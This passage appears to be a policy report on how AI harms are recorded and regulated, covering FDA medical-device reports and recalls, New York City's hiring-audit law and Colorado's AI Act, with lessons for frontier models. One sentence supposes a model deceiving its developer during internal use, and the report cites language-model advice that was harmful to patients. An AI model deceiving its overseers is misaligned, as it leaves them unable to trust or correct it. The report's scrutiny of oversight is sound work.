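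*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters article, compares reports about the same device before and after its maker added AI. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Over those three years, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Any later rise in reports could come from the algorithm, but also from more operations, more attention, or other changes to the product, so the comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of AI.

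*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and classified 108 as potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell, so the share potentially related to AI could be between 25 and 60 percent. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events, which traced 82 percent to problems in acquiring the data that the AI needed. Only 11 percent involved faults in the device, including its algorithm. Mistakes by people were proportionally more common in the events that harmed patients.

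Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would improve the labels but delay the reports. The crash order's sequence, in which the report comes first and the investigation follows, looks better. The device system lacks the later investigation, and the same problem would arise if a frontier developer investigated its own incidents.

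### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than reports, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting, but they do not separate AI faults from other faults. The 691-device study found 113 recalls of 40 devices. Software problems caused 85 of the recalls, and the causes of the others included a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease in a scanner that left marks on images of the head.

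In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether devices with weaker evidence were recalled more often. They followed 903 devices from authorisation to the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents report a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
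| No such study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about a study missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Before adjusting for other differences between the devices, those with missing information were almost three times as likely to be recalled as those with a clinical study. After adjustment, Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time a device with missing information was about 39 percent more likely to be recalled than a similar device with a study. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a risk anywhere from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high.

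The study treats this as an increased risk because its test required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above one. With 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, it could not estimate the effect precisely. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model predicts a 3.7 percent chance of recall in the first year if a clinical study exists and 5.4 percent if information about one is missing, but the intervals around the two predictions overlap almost completely.

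The clearest result is that devices combining software with a machine had a higher hazard of recall, with a ratio of 4.45 and an interval from 1.92 to 10.66, which excludes a ratio of 1 (no difference). Much of the recall record therefore concerns machines. Only 14 recalled devices were software alone, the kind most like a language model.

An earlier study, reported by MedTech Dive in 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This gives some support to the newer study's finding on clinical evidence, but the two studies cover largely the same devices, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate samples. The earlier study also found that about 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest faults that were present at launch and that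 more testing might have caught. This is useful for deciding how much testing to require before a frontier model's release, though it does not show which tests would have worked.

### Faults that no single patient reveals

The FDA built its reporting system for objects such as stents and artificial hips, which visibly break, but a prediction can be wrong without anything breaking. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells a patient he has an 80 percent chance of a disease that he turns out not to have. This is not a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. The error is visible only when all 100 cases are examined together, and the FDA's MAUDE database collects reports one case at a time.

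Gradual decline is hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 scans a year, 100 of which show a cancer. It used to find 90 of those cancers, and after the hospital buys a new scanner, it finds 80. Missed cancers have doubled from 10 to 20, but each extra miss looks like any of the ten that everyone expected, so no doctor has a reason to report it as a malfunction. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI, states that gradual degradation is not legally a reportable event, so the FDA's database cannot capture it.

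Such declines do occur. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a prediction model used across the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Researchers who tracked its performance over the years found that its false alarms increased and that the share of flagged patients who had the condition fell.

Bias is invisible in these reports for a related reason. If a skin-cancer tool wrongly flags harmless moles more often on pale skin, each error looks like an ordinary false alarm. The pattern appears only when someone compares groups of patients, and the reports do not record enough about patients to allow that comparison.

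Misuse is a little easier to see, because the FDA accepts reports of user error and the problem codes include one for usage. Ren and colleagues found that usage was the most common type of problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. But the code cannot capture cases where a doctor trusts the software too much. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly help. A clinician who accepts bad advice usually does not know it was bad and so has nothing to report. Nobody files a report, either, when doctors find a tool useless and ignore it.

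General-purpose models have all of these problems. A model may give slightly worse advice after an update, or worse advice in one language than in another, and no single conversation will show it. Incident reports will not reveal these problems, so a regulator that wants to find them has to ask for measurements. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a report each quarter if they have changed the training data or the conditions of use, together with an update on performance.

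### Approving software changes in advance

Under the traditional rules, a significant change to a device requires a new submission to the FDA. This requirement suits hip implants better than software, which manufacturers expect to update. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that fit the plan need no further submission.

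*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers followed such a plan to retrain Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The developers also had to keep patients in the test data out of the training data and show that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

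Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4 percent. It also checked whether public documents covered the four elements that the FDA recommends. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 90 percent of the plans had a public list of changes, 83 percent a testing protocol, 74 percent a plan for telling users, and 72 percent an assessment of the changes' impact. Only 72 percent had all four, so for about 12 of the 43 devices the public documents did not include everything the FDA had agreed to.

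The FDA presumably saw the full plans, and the gaps are in what it published. They still matter for evidence, because a hospital that notices a change in its software needs to know whether the change was planned and how the manufacturer tested it. Such changes are common, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a finding that 44.9 percent of AI radiology devices had received software-version updates.

Agreeing on a plan in advance is attractive for frontier models, since California leaves each large developer to explain what counts as a substantial modification. With a plan, the developer could not decide this after the fact. But Fibresolve does one job, and a regulator can largely judge from two numbers whether a new version does it as well. A new frontier model does thousands of jobs, some of which its developer discovers only after release, and a regulator cannot list in advance abilities it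 does not know about. Plans would work best for narrower changes, such as a new safety filter or a change to the instructions a model follows.

### Industry's case for the existing rules

In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* summarises the replies from manufacturers, who opposed a new system. AdvaMed, a trade association, wanted the FDA to rely on the quality management rules that already bind every device maker. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed what these rules require, including feedback monitoring, complaint handling and control of faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said companies already collect device logs and complaints.

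The argument is partly persuasive, because adding a box marked "drift" to a MAUDE form would achieve little if the person filling it in had no way to measure drift. The manufacturer, with logs from many hospitals, is much better placed to do so. But complaint handling works only when somebody complains, and a hospital that misses ten extra cancers does not know that it has anything to complain about. RAPS also notes that complaint handling is among the most frequent problems in FDA inspections under the new version of the quality rules, though this covers device makers in general. A company's quality files also stay with the company. It may use them to fix a fault, but another hospital, or a state drafting a law, cannot learn from them.

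The American Hospital Association disagreed with the manufacturers and asked for report fields that cover risks specific to AI. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after they are sold. Frontier developers could make almost the same argument as the manufacturers, since they too monitor their own services. A regulator could accept that argument and still ask for a summary of what the monitoring found.

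### Devices built on generative models

Almost all of this evidence comes from devices that do one task, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to help adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Yet in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. Outsiders learned the significance of UpDoc's clearance six months after it was granted, when the company announced what it called the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports.

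The delay is understandable because the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. It refers to a "Conversation Service" and to data that patients report by voice or text. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin system called d-Nav. The summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable", though the company did test whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

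The design also keeps the language model out of the most dangerous decision, choosing the dose. A doctor sets the treatment plan, and fixed rules calculate the insulin instructions from it. UpDoc's change plan requires every planned update to preserve this fixed calculation. The plan's six categories of update include new insulin products, extra languages and other ways of entering data, but not replacing the language model. Even a long, spotless safety record for UpDoc would therefore provide little evidence of how well a language model chooses doses. It could show whether patients and a language model understand each other, since a misheard blood-sugar reading might still lead to a wrong dose.

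General-purpose chatbots that people ask about chest pain or rely on for emotional support are generally not FDA-cleared devices, so their harmful answers mostly create no entries in MAUDE. Studies that begin with a known number of patients provide better evidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 clinics in Kenya that gave clinicians advice from a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, or 7.8 percent, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the model. Unlike MAUDE reports, these studies counted visits, which gave a rate of harmful advice, and followed patients, which showed that harmful advice did not always lead to harm.

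The FDA is considering methods of this kind in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026 that sets no policy. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says the agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, but that in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. The FDA may already be doing this on a small scale, since Innolitics reports that a generative product from the company Limbic is on sale under an FDA pilot that postpones much of the evidence until after launch.

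The paper also raises the possibility of master files for foundation models. Existing master files let suppliers give the FDA confidential technical information that device makers can rely on without seeing it. A frontier developer could use one to support every medical product built on its model, and the FDA would then hold information about the general-purpose model itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's general approach to risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that by early November the agency had received hundreds of comments and had not yet written its policy.

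## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software requires a comparison between groups, which reports on medical devices rarely allow. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to hire an outside auditor every year to compare the results by sex and race, and publish the figures. The figures provide little information about bias in hiring software, partly because nobody knows which employers the law covers. They are more useful for learning how companies and a city agency behave when disclosure is required.

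### What an employer must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend people, if an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It applies to the screening of job applicants and of employees seeking promotion. A program that ranks CVs is a typical example, while spreadsheets and junk-mail filters are exempt. An employer that uses a covered tool has these duties:

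1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date on which it began using the tool.
3. It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but employers do not have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The vendor that built the software has no duties under the law, although it often holds the data an auditor needs.

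### Working out an impact ratio

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 90 women and passes 30 of the men and 18 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, which gives the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{18/90}{30/100} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, whatever the employer intended. The tool in this example fails the test with a ratio of 0.67, though it would have passed if it had selected 22 women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish this result and keep using the tool. By contrast, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois's human rights law has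 prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also requires notice.

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for every combination of sex and race, so a full audit has 23 ratios. The required calculations do not include a test of whether a gap could be due to chance. With 190 applicants, a tool that favours neither sex would produce a gap as large as the one above about one time in nine. With 19,000 applicants, the same rates could not plausibly be due to chance.

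If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median applicant. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### How the rules narrowed the law

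The Council left the definition of "substantially assist" to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which settled the wording in April 2023 after publishing two drafts and taking public comments. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

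An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, but not if it weighs all three equally. Two employers could run the same software on the same applicants, and the law would cover only one of them.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 comments in the final round. Vendors asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil-society groups asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, but the department kept it. SHRM, the human resources association, also reports that late drafting narrowed the law, which at first covered most such tools. The final rule did widen the definition of machine learning, but it also let auditors exclude any group making up less than 2 percent of the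 data, which in practice mostly removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents in autumn 2023. Each student searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The employers were mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

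| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a New York City job listed | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none listed | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95 percent of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a tool the law covers, or might have decided that its tool does not count. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit on a page too well hidden for the students to find. It might also have an audit and be withholding it, which would be a breach. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers complied but cannot show that any of the others did not.

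The compliance rate is unknown because the employers' websites don't show how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The rate could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the law covered all of them, to 100 percent, if it covered only the 18 that posted an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is lawful but can't be distinguished from noncompliance by looking at its website. One employer posted an audit along with a disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

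Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a crowd-sourced tracker that listed 25 companies with posted reports. That November, Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) attributed the low take-up to the city's strict definition, which let most employers conclude they were exempt.

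Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing only flattering results, but does not prove that they do.

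### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, all 116 audits the team could find up to November 2024, and reports that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 is a rate of 2.3 percent. If low ratios fell at random at that rate, about 42 percent of full audits with 23 ratios would still contain one, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. The tools look fairer when one counts low ratios than when one counts audits that contain them.

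Missing data are a bigger obstacle. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 90 women, a ratio of 1, but another 30 applicants left the question blank. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 27 out of 120 and the ratio 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.58. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published ratios and found that 70 percent could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind the bounds is extreme. Under a milder one, in which the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

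Some audits contained no real evidence. The rules allow invented or borrowed test data when real data are too scarce. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result could not have depended on the tool.

The audits are also hard to follow over time. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The reports often did not identify the software version, so a ratio could have changed because the tool, the applicants, or the auditor's choice of data had changed.

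### Two complaints in two years

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of complaints at two.

The low number of complaints is easy to explain. The city's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had. Those who did try to complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical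 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so the department missed most of these potential violations even among the employers that had done the most to comply.

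Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though their firm sells the audits that the law requires and benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and help from the city's technology office. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

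The department had little basis for its confidence. It had received two complaints and had reviewed only companies that had published audits, so it would have seen almost no evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

Lack of legal power is a doubtful excuse. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first, but it creates no special right to inspect an employer's software.

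In 2026 the agency gained a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and in October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was working on a broader strategy. It is unclear whether the agency has yet used its new capacity to bring a case under Local Law 144.

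### The first pancake

One of the 17 auditors and other experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed defended the law as a first attempt that was bound to go badly but that later attempts needed in order to improve. This defence has some merit, because firms have gained experience with audits. By late 2024, 11 organisations had carried out the published audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm built to automate the work, and they offer its lessons to other cities and states. Other firms prepare clients for an audit, advise them afterwards, or certify that another auditor's work was sound.

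The audits also seem to have changed some clients. One auditor said the audit left companies with a single document describing their AI system, which gave staff outside the technical team a way to discuss it. Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they think it is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

Firms offering services under the law don't agree on basic terms such as "auditor." Some refused to call themselves auditors because they believed an auditor must not give advice. Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising, and some employers had another department of their own company do the audit. Auditors also reported that people in the trade guess applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because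 half the population is.

### Coverage and audits for frontier developers

Frontier laws also make companies publish documents about themselves, but they define who is covered better, by using numerical thresholds. California's is 10^26 training operations, and New York State's RAISE Act applies to developers with revenue of $500 million or more, according to the compliance firm GLACIS. An employer can escape Local Law 144 by adjusting the weights in its hiring procedure, but a developer cannot easily make a training run smaller after the fact. If a developer above the threshold failed to publish a required document, outsiders would have good reason to call it a breach.

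But once SB 53 applies to a developer, the developer itself still judges what counts as a substantial modification and, initially, whether an event was a critical safety incident. If it reports no incidents for a year, an outsider could not tell whether none happened, nobody noticed one, or its lawyers decided that an event did not qualify. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to record the events they considered but decided not to report, and by reading a sample of those records. Similar record-keeping would have helped in New York City, where employers did not have to write down why they thought they were exempt.

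Enforcement by complaint would probably work even worse for frontier models than it did for hiring. A rejected applicant at least knows she applied for a job, but the public has no way of knowing that a model deceived its developer during internal use. The people who could complain are mostly the developer's employees.

If states require outside audits of frontier developers, one of the New York auditors' worst problems should be smaller. They had to get data from vendors that had no obligations under the law, while a frontier developer holds most of the relevant records itself. Agreeing on what to measure would be harder, because no formula comparable to the city's impact ratio exists for whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even with the impact ratio, the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as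 Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors also applied the formula differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with.

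## Colorado's law on AI in important decisions, and how industry responded

New York City's audits cover only hiring decisions. In May 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law, usually called the Colorado AI Act, covering AI used in hiring, lending, housing, health care and other important decisions. It never took effect. Legislators postponed it, a federal court paused its enforcement, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Colorado therefore has no data on how AI systems treated people under the Act, but it has a two-year record of how companies and officials behaved between the law's passage and its replacement.

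### Separate duties for builders and users

The Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines a consequential decision as one that significantly affects whether a Colorado resident gets a service or opportunity, or on what terms. It covers decisions in eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system counted as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one.

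The Act gave separate duties to developers, who build or substantially change a system, and deployers, who use it. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results by race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics.

Under Colorado's law, a vendor selling a bank software to help decide who gets a loan would have had to tell the bank what the software was for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it was likely to fail and how the vendor had tested it for discrimination. The bank would have had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change to the software. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. If it refused someone a loan, it would have had to give that person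 its reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses using such software could be exempt from some of these duties if they had fewer than 50 employees.

If either company discovered that the software had caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the Act. Deployers would also have had to check every system for discrimination at least once a year. The federal crash-reporting order requires companies to report failures but not to search for them. The Act might have shown whether companies that must search for their own failures find and report them, which would be useful evidence for regulators of frontier models.

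Under the Act, however, the state's open-records law would not have applied to impact assessments that companies gave the attorney general, so outsiders, including other states, would have depended on whatever he chose to publish.

### From a reluctant signature to a replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In his signing statement, he objected that the Act regulated the results of AI decisions regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate, and he urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, according to xAI's later complaint against him (2026).

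Attempts to amend the Act failed in the 2025 regular session, so Polis called a special session that August. Legislators passed a bill whose title referred to more transparency for algorithmic systems, but its only change to the Act was to move the start date. Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). A task force he convened then spent six months on a new framework, and Colorado House Democrats say the Act's replacement adopted many of the task force's recommendations.

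| When | What happened | When duties would begin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the Act | 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Special session postpones it | 30 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | Federal court pauses enforcement | Two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the Act |
| May 2026 | Legislature replaces the Act | 1 January 2027 |
| October 2026 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for more time | 12 months after the final rules |

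xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026. National Law Review (2026) lists its grounds as free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade between them. xAI argued that the Act would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred. The US Justice Department joined two weeks later. The Justice Department objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

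Colorado did not defend its law in court. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge halted enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the judge did not rule on the merits and paused enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the Act. The legislature replaced it within weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Polis signed the new law on 14 May.

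The lawsuit continued after the Act was repealed, with enforcement suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer thinks many of xAI's legal theories may also hold up against the new law. Even so, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a November column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats 1 January 2027 as the compliance date for companies. Colorado's Act was the only state law named in the White House's 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a federal proposal still cited the Act in July, two months after its repeal.

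### What the new law will record

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision and drops legal services from the list of covered areas. It removes the special duty of care on discrimination, though companies remain liable under ordinary anti-discrimination law. It also changes what evidence the state will get.

| Record | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
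|---|---|---|
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Report to the attorney general after discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | No |
| Public list of the types of system a company uses | Yes | No |
| Software version, for a person who receives a bad decision | No | Yes, on request |
| Yearly public count of enforcement actions | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

The version numbers are an improvement on the New York City audits, which often leave unclear which release of a program they cover. A rejected applicant or her lawyer could learn which release was used to evaluate her. Companies must also keep compliance records for three years, and these may include change logs.

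The enforcement counts will be less useful. They cover lawsuits filed and completed, and the 60-day periods in which companies may fix violations without penalty. The reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so the attorney general must send the legislature only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. Neither will include the number of companies the law covers, so a low count will be as hard to interpret as New York City's.

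The state does not seem to expect to do much checking of compliance. McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*, first estimated that the new law would require $100,403 and 0.8 of a full-time post at the Department of Law, then cut the estimate to $46,190 and 0.4 of a post after hearing from the department. The lower figure is about two extra days of staff time a week to cover all the employers, lenders, landlords and insurers in Colorado that are subject to the law.

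### What companies said

Companies criticised the 2024 Act for its breadth, its burden on businesses adopting AI, and uncertainty about what it required, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). They were predicting the effects of duties that nobody had yet performed. Officials shared one of the larger fears, that the Act would drive business out of Colorado. But moving its head office alone would not have exempted a company, because the Act applied to anyone doing business in the state. A bank that moved from Denver to Dallas would still have had to comply if it kept lending to Coloradans.

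Industry's comments on the new law's draft rules are more specific and therefore easier to check. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the test for whether a tool materially influenced a decision. Under the attorney general's draft of 6 October, influence is presumed if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argued that agreement does not prove influence, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently.

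His logic is right. If a program recommends rejecting 70 of 100 applicants, and a manager who ignores it also rejects 70, the two will agree on about 58 of the 100 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). But a company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. Under Colorado's draft, unlike New York City's rules, an employer that considers its software exempt would have to produce evidence if challenged, and the employer is the party most likely to have it.

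Crenshaw also objected to requiring companies to name the source of each piece of personal data behind an adverse decision. He argued that the statute requires only categories, but this reading is doubtful because the text says "types, categories, and sources". He had a stronger practical point, that a company may not know where its vendor's data broker got the data. He also asked for 45 days rather than 15 to tell people which other companies hold their data. A regulator could test both the practical point and the need for more time by asking a few companies to trace one real decision back to its data.

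At the 26 October hearing, technology and banking groups sought changes to the rules and more time to comply, while EPIC and two allied consumer groups called for stronger rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### What companies did

The clearest industry response to Colorado's law was xAI's lawsuit against it. Trade groups also worked on the law's text. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, marked up a copy of the Act that is among the legislature's documents. xAI has since fought another narrow rule, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation.

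Preparation for the Act is much harder to see. The law firm Proskauer (2026) advised employers in April to prepare as though the Act would start on 30 June. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, called the replacement a six-month reprieve for organisations that had been preparing, and noted that it removed the heaviest tasks. Advice to prepare does not show that clients did so. The duty to publish a list of systems never began, so outsiders could not tell a company with a finished compliance programme from one that had done nothing.

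### Cost, and willingness to fight

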